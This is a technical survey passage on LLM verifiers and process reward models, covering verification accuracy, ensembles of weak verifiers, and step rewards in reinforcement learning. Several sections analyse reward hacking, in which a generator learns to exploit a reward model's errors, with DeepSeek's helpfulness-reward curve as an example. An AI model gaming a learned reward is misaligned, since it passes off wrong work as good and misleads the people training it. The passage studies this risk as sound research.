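In Zhou and colleagues' results, TPR was mostly above 0.7 and rose slightly as generators became stronger, but TNR fell sharply. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. If half of the solutions to a problem are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones, filtering raises the share of correct solutions from 50% to 74% when TNR is 0.68, but only to 52% when TNR is 0.17.

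The team measured TNR only on problems for which every generator had produced a wrong solution, so harder problems do not explain this fall. They attribute it to weak generators making more obvious mistakes. They had GPT-4.1-mini check almost 99,000 wrong responses for contradictions, basic calculation errors and missing answers, and it found fewer of these in responses from stronger generators. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer.

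Some of the fall from 0.68 to 0.17 may occur because the verifier and the stronger generator are both Qwen models and could overlook the same errors. The team cites concurrent work that found verification across model families particularly effective. But TNR fell for nearly all the verifiers, so a shared family explains at most part of the fall. TNR also fell, though less steeply, for Qwen3 models with 8B and 32B parameters that reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

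### Where a stronger verifier helps

On hard problems, verifiers rejected more of the correct solutions. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a verifier that got the problem wrong could reject a right answer. GPT-4o made this mistake in 39.1% of its rejections of correct solutions to hard problems. For example, on a problem about Alice and Bob exchanging coloured balls, Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution. The problem had also misled OpenAI's PRM in 2023.

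Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the average share of attempts in which their 15 models solved it. The benefit of a stronger verifier depended on this share:

- On problems solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 0.65. Stronger verifiers helped little because even they often failed to solve the problems.
- On problems solved in 40% to 50% of attempts, it rose steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve them, with a correlation above 0.9.
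- On easy problems, many verifiers could find the answer, so solving ability no longer separated them well. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their verification scores differed by about 0.1.

A strong verifier therefore helps most reliably on problems of medium difficulty, though even there the improvement can be modest. Qwen3-32B solved the medium problems in about 80% of its attempts and had a balanced accuracy of about 0.75 as a verifier, compared with 0.70 for a model that solved them in about half of its attempts.

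A newer model can be stronger than a larger, older one. On problems solved in 20% to 30% of attempts, Qwen3-32B solved about 60%, while the older Qwen2.5-72B, which has more than twice as many parameters, solved about 40%. A newer, smaller model may therefore verify better and cost less to run.

In a direct comparison of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers, GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard problems, and with strong generators, because neither verifier helped much in these cases. With strong generators, filtering with either verifier raised accuracy by at most about 10 points. In all three cases, the cheaper verifier is nearly as good, and using no verifier may be better still.

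### What the 75.7% figure means

When GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 to 2.5 points, or by 75.7%. GPT-4o filtered out more of the smaller generator's mistakes because they were easier to detect. This result comes from 181 mathematics problems that the models solved in 70% to 80% of attempts. On the complete problem sets, verification narrowed the gap between the weak and strong generators in most pairs by only 30% to 50%.

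Replacing the 27B generator with the 9B one also saves little compute if GPT-4o judges every solution. To estimate compute, Zhou and colleagues assume that GPT-4o uses 100 billion parameters per token. If it only read the solutions, the compute per sample would be proportional to 9 + 100 with the small generator and 27 + 100 with the large one, a saving of 14%. The saving is even smaller because GPT-4o also writes out its judgements.

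On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o scored 95.2% as a generator. Qwen3-4B scored 93.8% alone and 95.4% with GPT-4o as its verifier. The team reports a 2.5-fold reduction in GPT-4o tokens, from 482 per solution to 193 per judgement. But Qwen3-4B's solutions averaged 551 tokens, so the 193 cannot include reading them. As a verifier, GPT-4o read and wrote about 744 tokens per solution, more than the 482 it wrote as a generator. Verification therefore didn't reduce GPT-4o's computation here, though it can still cost less because providers often charge less for reading tokens than for writing them.

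These results are limited evidence about trained verifiers. A prompted model has to give a yes-or-no verdict, while a trained scorer only has to rank solutions, so the scorer can be useful even if it rates most wrong solutions highly. It has also been trained on many correctly labeled mistakes from its generator. The TNR of 0.17 therefore doesn't show that a trained 72B verifier would do as poorly on Qwen3-32B's solutions. Zhou and colleagues also mainly measured the average accuracy of the accepted solutions, not the accuracy of the single answer that best-of-n or weighted voting returns.

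The study does offer a practical way to choose a size. The team measured each pairing's balanced accuracy on half of the problems and used it to choose a model for the other half. With Qwen3-32B as the verifier, this method selected a 2B Gemma generator for easy problems, 9B for medium ones and 27B for hard ones. On easier problems, the small generators came close to the large one's accuracy with less compute. The method requires problems that have known answers and are about as difficult as those the system will be used on.

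### Combining many weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 existing verifiers, mostly of 7B to 72B parameters, including both reward models and language models prompted as judges. Their method, Weaver, converts every score into a vote to accept or reject, then weights the votes by each verifier's estimated accuracy.

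The odds formula shows why this can work. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and three verifiers each have a TPR and TNR of 0.7. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If the verifiers make mistakes independently, a solution that all three accept has a 93% chance of being correct. A solution accepted by a single better verifier, with both rates at 0.9, has only a 90% chance.

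Weaver estimates the rates almost without labelled solutions, by measuring how often pairs of verifiers agree. Let π be the share of correct solutions, $a_i$ the probability that verifier i accepts a correct one, and $b_i$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If mistakes are independent, verifiers i and j both accept with probability

$$\pi a_i a_j+(1-\pi)b_i b_j$$

With π = 0.5, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, each verifier accepts half of the solutions, and two verifiers accept the same one 34% of the time, compared with 25% if each accepted half at random. The extra agreement indicates how accurate they are. Weaver estimates the rates that best match all the observed pairs, and it needs known answers for only 1% of the problems, mainly to estimate π and set the thresholds for accepting. The estimates can be wrong if the verifiers tend to accept the same wrong solutions, because that agreement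 also looks like accuracy.

The team drew 100 solutions per problem, using verifiers of up to 72B for the 70B generator and of up to 8B for the 8B generator. On MATH-500, the results were:

| Generator | Majority voting | Weaver | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 80.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |

Weaver gained about the same number of points over majority voting with both generators, which was two thirds of the possible gain with the 70B model and about a third with the 8B model. Weaver with the 8B generator still scored below majority voting with the 70B generator. Weighting was essential, since an unweighted average of ten highly ranked reward models scored 75.4% with the 70B generator, below the 78.0% for a single solution.

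Weaver's 93.4% on MATH-500 may be slightly optimistic, because it equals the best result in tests of four rules for discarding poor verifiers. Accuracy in those tests ranged from 83.4% to 93.4%. Keeping all the verifiers gave 90.4%, still well above majority voting.

Adding verifiers improved accuracy by up to 8.5% over the best single one, with diminishing returns as their errors overlapped. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the full system uses 35.35 exaFLOPs (35.35 × 10¹⁸ operations) per problem, so it is a compute-heavy alternative to one large verifier.

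To reduce the compute Weaver needs, they trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict its combined scores. Running this model on a 70B generator's solutions adds only 0.57% to the compute used to generate them, which matches the ratio of the two models' sizes (0.4/70). The paper reports in one place that the small model keeps 98.7% of Weaver's performance and in another that it keeps 98.2%. It also reports compute savings of both 99.97% and 97.3%, perhaps because only the lower figure includes generation. The small model was trained on 80% of the data from each benchmark and tested on the rest, so it may not do as well on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

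### Giving a small verifier tools or more time

Some checks are hard for a small model but easy for a program. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked Llama models to check lists of three-digit calculations. The 1B model became much less accurate as the lists grew, while the 3B model's accuracy stayed stable. The 1B model lost much less accuracy when it could write and run code.

Their method, T1, checks each solution in two stages. A small model first turns the solution's calculations into a program, runs it and rejects the solution if the results don't support it. A verifier then scores the remaining solutions, and weighted voting picks the answer. The team fine-tuned the small models on examples written by larger ones, including GPT-4o-mini.

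With 64 solutions per problem on MATH-500, a 1B verifier that wrote its judgements and used the code filter beat an 8B verifier without the filter. For each solution, the 1B generator wrote 574 tokens, the verifier 4,431 and the code filter 611. Kang and colleagues calculate that adding the filter increases compute as much as making the verifier 1.14 times larger, whereas going from 1B to 8B makes it eight times larger.

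Although the verifier was small, the system with the filter used almost 12 times as much compute as generation alone, counting the tokens that each stage reads and writes. That factor is slightly higher than the one for adding a 72B scorer to a 7B generator. An 8B verifier writing judgements of the same length would have raised it to about 71.

The filter helped in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability, but not in geometry. It improved results on level 2 to 4 MATH problems but worsened them on level 5, the hardest. A program can confirm that a calculation is correct even when it was the wrong calculation to make. The filter also cannot restore a correct solution that it has rejected.

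Kang and colleagues also make a theoretical argument. A verifier that has to memorise whether a + b = c for numbers below M must memorise about 2M³ combinations. If it can use a program to do the sum, it doesn't need to memorise any. A model that had learned the ordinary method of addition wouldn't need to memorise them either, so the argument applies only to verifiers that depend on memorised sums.

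More reasoning can also make up for size. *Hard2Verify* (2025) is a benchmark for judging individual steps in solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems. Its step-level scores for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were:

| Verifier | Little reasoning | Much reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.69 | 70.93 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.46 | 74.64 |

The smaller model scored 9 points higher with a lot of reasoning than the larger model did with little. At the same level of reasoning, the larger model led by only 2 to 4 points. Sampling several short judgements did not improve scores as much. Longer judgements take more compute, and the larger model takes less compute to run than its total size suggests, because both models use only some of their parameters for each token. The scores therefore show that reasoning can matter more than size, but not which verifier is better for the same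 compute.

### Weak, equal and strong generators

There is good evidence for pairing a large verifier with a weaker generator, provided the generator often produces correct solutions. In TinyGSM, adding parameters to the verifier worked better than adding them to the generator. In Liu, Gao and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, a 7B generator with search and a 7B PRM did slightly better than majority voting with a 72B generator. The PRMs had special training in mathematics and the generators did not, so the comparison partly reflects that training. The results also suggest starting with a 7B verifier, since moving to a 72B verifier added 3 points but took several times the compute. If the weak generator almost never solves a problem, only a better generator will help.

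Using a verifier as large as the generator doubles the compute, which is easiest to justify once majority voting has stopped improving much with more samples. In TinyGSM, equal-sized pairs beat a single solution by 5 to 13 points, but the paper gives no majority-voting figure for comparison. In the 2022 DeepMind study, a 70B verifier removed a third of the errors left by majority voting with a 70B generator. But the gain can be small. With a 7B generator, best-of-8 selection using the Qwen team's 7B PRM scored only 1.4 points higher than majority voting.

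A short yes-or-no judgement from a general model is a poor choice when the generator is stronger than the verifier, because the verifier will probably accept most of the wrong solutions. The evidence better supports a small scorer trained on the generator's own mistakes. Montgomery and colleagues' 1.5B verifier used so little compute that even a gain of a few points was worthwhile, provided that its scores were used only to weight the votes. The distilled Weaver model also suggests that a verifier can be much smaller than its generator if larger models supply its training labels. None of these studies tested different sizes of trained scorer with a current frontier model as the generator, so the best size ratio for such a model is unknown.

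## Process reward models as a training signal for larger generators

A PRM's scores can serve as rewards when a generator is trained with reinforcement learning. This is harder than using the PRM to choose among a finished generator's solutions, because the generator can learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes. DeepSeek decided against PRMs when it trained R1. Later studies have used process rewards to improve generators of up to 7B parameters, but the only method tested at two sizes beat final-answer rewards on average at the smaller size and not at 7B.

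### Choosing a sample and rewarding a generator

Many recent systems train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the generator writes a group of solutions, and solution i receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58.

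If every solution is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing from the problem. This is common on hard problems. A PRM can still rank the failed solutions, which is the main reason to want one during training.

Training on a PRM's scores is riskier than using them for selection, because training optimizes the scores much harder. Best-of-n can make a solution at most n times as likely as before. Suppose the PRM overrates a certain kind of wrong solution, which makes up one in 10,000 samples. With best-of-64, it will appear among the samples for only 0.6% of problems. But if each training update raises its odds by 5%, it will make up 63% of all samples after 200 updates. By then, the PRM is scoring a generator quite unlike the one it was tested on.

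Training also uses every score, whereas best-of-n uses only the highest. A PRM that ranks a right solution first but gives high scores to all the wrong ones is excellent for selection. If its scores are added to the reward for right answers during training, though, they may reinforce the wrong solutions too.

### DeepSeek's case for checking final answers

DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives three reasons for setting PRMs aside:

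- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling does not scale.
- A model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra compute and complicates the training process.

The last reason also applies to trained ORMs, and DeepSeek used neither kind of verifier to reward mathematical reasoning. Instead, a program compared the final answer with the reference. The researchers agreed that PRMs rank samples well and can help guide a search, but argued that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small compared with the added computation.

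DeepSeek-R1-Zero provides strong evidence that final-answer rewards can work. It started from a base model with 671 billion parameters (37 billion active per token) and trained without worked solutions, and its single-answer accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Over 10,400 updates of 512 solutions each, it wrote more than 5 million solutions, which would have given it many opportunities to find a learned verifier's weak points if one had scored them. Training penalised the generator for moving away from a reference model, but the team replaced that reference with the latest generator every 400 updates, so the generator could still drift a long way.

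There is much less evidence against PRMs. The passages that reject them give no accuracy for a generator trained with one. DeepSeek published a curve showing reward hacking, but for a different reward model, one trained to judge how helpful a response is. As training continued, the helpfulness score rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used its preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates in R1's final stage. The curve supports the general worry about learned rewards, but a PRM trained on mathematical steps might fail more slowly or in other ways. DeepSeek also cautioned that its failed attempts with PRMs did not prove the approach unworkable.

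DeepSeek still used learned judgement when collecting solutions for a later round of fine-tuning. Its V3 language model compared some answers with the reference answers. DeepSeek found this kind of judging robust against reward hacking for short, well-defined answers. Because the judge has a reference answer, it doesn't need to assess whether the reasoning is sound.

### The same reward models in both roles

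Gan and colleagues provide the direct comparison that DeepSeek's paper lacks, though with a much smaller generator. They tested their PRM and several alternatives in best-of-n selection, and also used each one to train Qwen3-4B on 8,000 problems. They deliberately limited the PRM's influence by using step scores only when all eight solutions to a problem were wrong. Otherwise, final answers determined the reward.

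In the table, best-of-n accuracy is an average over six generators on MATH-500, and accuracy after training is an average over six benchmarks.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | ProcessBench | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – | 63.0% |
| Step labels only | 69.1% | 56.6% | 59.0% |
| Step labels and its own confident guesses | 66.1% | 2.1% | 61.8% |
| Outcome labels only | 73.9% | 37.6% | 62.9% |
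| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 74.1% | 70.5% | 63.3% |
| Gan and colleagues' PRM | 74.4% | 65.8% | 65.4% |

The PRM trained only on step labels raised the best-of-n score by almost 5 points, but a generator trained with it scored 4 points lower than one trained on final answers alone. The generator had scored 59.2% before any training, so using the PRM erased the gain from reinforcement learning. A verifier that improves selection can therefore make training worse, even when its scores are used only on problems where every attempt failed.

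A reward model's ability to find errors was a poor predictor of its usefulness in training. The model trained on outcome labels scored 19 points lower on ProcessBench, which tests error detection, than the one trained on step labels, but the generator trained with it scored almost 4 points higher.

Training with Gan and colleagues' own PRM beat final-answer training by 2.4 points, and the entire lead comes from AIME, where accuracy was 38.9% with the PRM and 23.3% without it. On the other five benchmarks, the averages were 70.7% with the PRM and 70.9% without it. The AIME gain could still be real, because the PRM supplied rewards only on problems that were very hard for the generator. Two of the other reward models in the table, the Qwen PRM and the one trained on outcome labels, also raised AIME accuracy, to 31.1%. But each AIME has only 30 problems, so a method that helps only there needs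 testing on more problems of similar difficulty.

### Removing the bonus for wrong solutions

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses a PRM on every problem but adjusts its scores for wrong solutions. Wrong solutions received an average raw score of about 0.56 in the experiments, so adding the raw scores to the reward would have given most of them a substantial bonus.

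Their method, PROGRS, subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions in a group from each of them. If $S_i$ is the PRM's score for solution i, the adjusted score is

$$\tilde S_i=\begin{cases}S_i & \text{if the final answer is right}\\ S_i-\bar S_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Training then uses the ordinary advantage from final answers plus $\lambda\tilde S_i$, where $\lambda$ sets the PRM's influence. Wrong solutions get no bonus on average, but those the PRM scores higher still rank above those it scores lower.

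Suppose one of four solutions is right, so the final-answer advantages are 1.73 for the right one and −0.58 for each of the others. If the PRM gives the wrong solutions scores of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.45 and λ is 1, adding the raw scores changes their advantages to 0.12, −0.08 and −0.13, and training would make the first wrong solution more likely. Adding centred scores instead gives −0.43, −0.63 and −0.68, so all three become less likely.

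One case from the experiments involves finding the largest value of

$$\frac{wx+xy+yz}{w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2}$$

for positive numbers. The generator assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4, but the maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The solution was well organised and applied plausible inequalities, so the PRM scored it 0.736. The wrong solutions in its group averaged 0.643, which left a bonus of only 0.093 after centring.

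Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring leaves the average update unchanged and only makes it less noisy. That would be true if they subtracted the same constant from every solution. Subtracting it only from wrong ones has a different effect. If π(o) is the probability that the generator writes solution o, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1[o\text{ is wrong}]\,\nabla\log\pi(o)\big]=\nabla P(\text{wrong})=-\nabla P(\text{right})$$

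so the subtraction adds a push towards right answers, in proportion to the average score removed. This is probably much of the reason that centring works. When the team subtracted one average from all the solutions in a group of four, accuracy on MATH-500 was 63.8%, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS with the same number of samples.

The method also lowers a solution's score when the PRM's confidence fluctuates between neighbouring steps. With a 1.5B generator and eight solutions per problem, removing this penalty reduced MATH-500 accuracy from 74.9% to 71.8%, while removing centring reduced it to 67.8%, slightly below the 68.4% from final-answer training with eight solutions. Averaged over all six benchmarks, however, uncentred scores did about 1.5 points better than final-answer training, which suggests that a PRM does not always ruin reinforcement learning.

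### From a 1.5B to a 7B generator

In the main comparison, PROGRS used eight solutions per problem and the outcome-only baseline used 16. A 7B PRM scored the steps for both generator sizes. The baseline in the 7B columns is the stronger of the two that the team trained, presumably the one with 16 solutions.

| Benchmark | 1.5B, final answers | 1.5B, PROGRS | 7B, final answers | 7B, PROGRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
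| AIME 2024 | 8.7% | 12.0% | 24.0% | 22.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| MATH-500 | 69.7% | 74.9% | 77.3% | 81.5% |
| Minerva Math | 18.8% | 22.1% | 36.0% | 37.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.0% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| Average | 31.5% | 35.6% | 42.6% | 42.1% |

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues write that the 7B version "matches or exceeds" the baseline with half the rollouts (solutions sampled during training), but it falls short on three of the six benchmarks. The AIME differences are smaller than one problem. The 9-point deficit on AMC 2023 is harder to dismiss, especially because the 7B generator scored slightly lower there than the 1.5B generator trained in the same way. The gain on MATH-500 is 21 problems.

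At 1.5B, PROGRS was ahead on all six benchmarks, by 4 points on average. At 7B, its average was half a point behind. With four solutions per problem, it beat the 16-solution baseline on five of six benchmarks at 1.5B but lost to the stronger baseline on all six at 7B. One possible reason for the weaker results at 7B is that the PRM was nearly five times the size of the 1.5B generator but no larger than the 7B one, so its feedback was less useful to the larger generator. Two generator sizes are too few to confirm this, and the team did not try a larger PRM.

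Halving the rollouts does not halve the compute, because the PRM has to score every solution. By the usual operation counts for generating, scoring and training on text, eight rollouts with a 7B PRM take about 8% more compute than 16 without one if the generator has 1.5B parameters, but nearly 40% less if it has 7B. The method's advantage at 7B is therefore that it reaches similar average accuracy with less compute.

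Both generators were also far from the state of the art. The best 7B result on MATH-500 was 81.5%, whereas the R1-distilled Qwen 7B model had scored 92.8% in 2025 with no reinforcement learning of its own. Answers in these experiments could be no longer than 4,096 tokens.

### Scoring long, untidy reasoning

Another problem is that long-reasoning models often make false starts and corrections in their thinking, but most PRMs were trained only on clean solutions like those that come after the thinking.

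Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, tested how much this matters by using PRMs to select training data. They took the 1,000 solutions that each PRM scored highest from a set of 59,000 by a Gemini model, all of which included its long reasoning. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each selection. This is imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but in both cases what the generator learns depends on the PRM's scores.

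| Who selected the 1,000 solutions | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7% | 68.4% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B PRM | 13.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3% | 77.0% |
| The same 72B PRM, reading only the tidy solution | 36.7% | 77.8% |
| People | 33.3% | 78.8% |

The Math-Shepherd PRM chose worse data than random selection did. The 72B Qwen PRM chose better data than the 7B one and came close to the human selection. The 72B PRM did slightly better still when it ignored the long reasoning, as Montgomery and colleagues' small ORM had done when it chose answers.

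Zou and colleagues then built a PRM for long reasoning, trained on 10,000 examples. Its training target for each thinking step combines three scores: how closely the step resembles the matching step of the final solution, how GPT-4o rates its soundness, and how well it follows from the previous step. They report that the 7B version improved accuracy by an average of 4.5% when used in reinforcement learning and 12.1% when used to select fine-tuning data.

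The combined score gives the most weight to the largest of a step's three scores, which could allow reward hacking. A step that scores 0.9 for resemblance, 0.1 for soundness and 0.2 for continuity gets a combined score of 0.54, while a plain average would be 0.4. A generator could therefore earn a moderate reward for steps that stay on topic but are wrong. The risk would probably grow over a longer training run.

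### Proofs, and what developers have documented

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek returned to learned verifiers for proofs, which have no final answer to check. It trained a language model to find faults in proofs and used that model to improve a proof generator. It also introduced meta-verification, a check on the verifier's criticisms, which greatly reduced the number of faults the verifier invented. The generator learned to look for problems in its own proof and fix them before submitting it.

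The researchers alternated between improving the verifier and using it to improve the generator. As proofs became harder to judge, they spent more compute on verification and used the results as new training labels, without human annotators. Updating the verifier should make it harder for the generator to exploit a fixed set of flaws, though that is an inference from the design. It also requires repeated retraining, which DeepSeek had cited as a drawback of PRMs in the R1 paper.

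The two papers document that DeepSeek rewarded R1's mathematical reasoning by checking final answers and later trained a proof generator with a learned verifier. They do not establish that PRMs fail at R1's scale, because DeepSeek published no matched comparison at that scale, and they do not cover how other developers train their models. The success with proofs also does not show that step scores would improve training on problems whose answers a program can check.

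Among the studies covered here, the largest generator in a controlled comparison of process and outcome rewards is still the 70B model that Uesato and colleagues trained on grade-school problems in 2022. The two kinds of reward gave nearly equal results. For GRPO-style training, the largest is the 7B generator that Rezaei Ravari and colleagues used. Results at that size may not carry over to much larger models. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning on final answers barely improved a 7B and a 16B model on AIME, and the team saw substantial gains only with models of 32B parameters or more.
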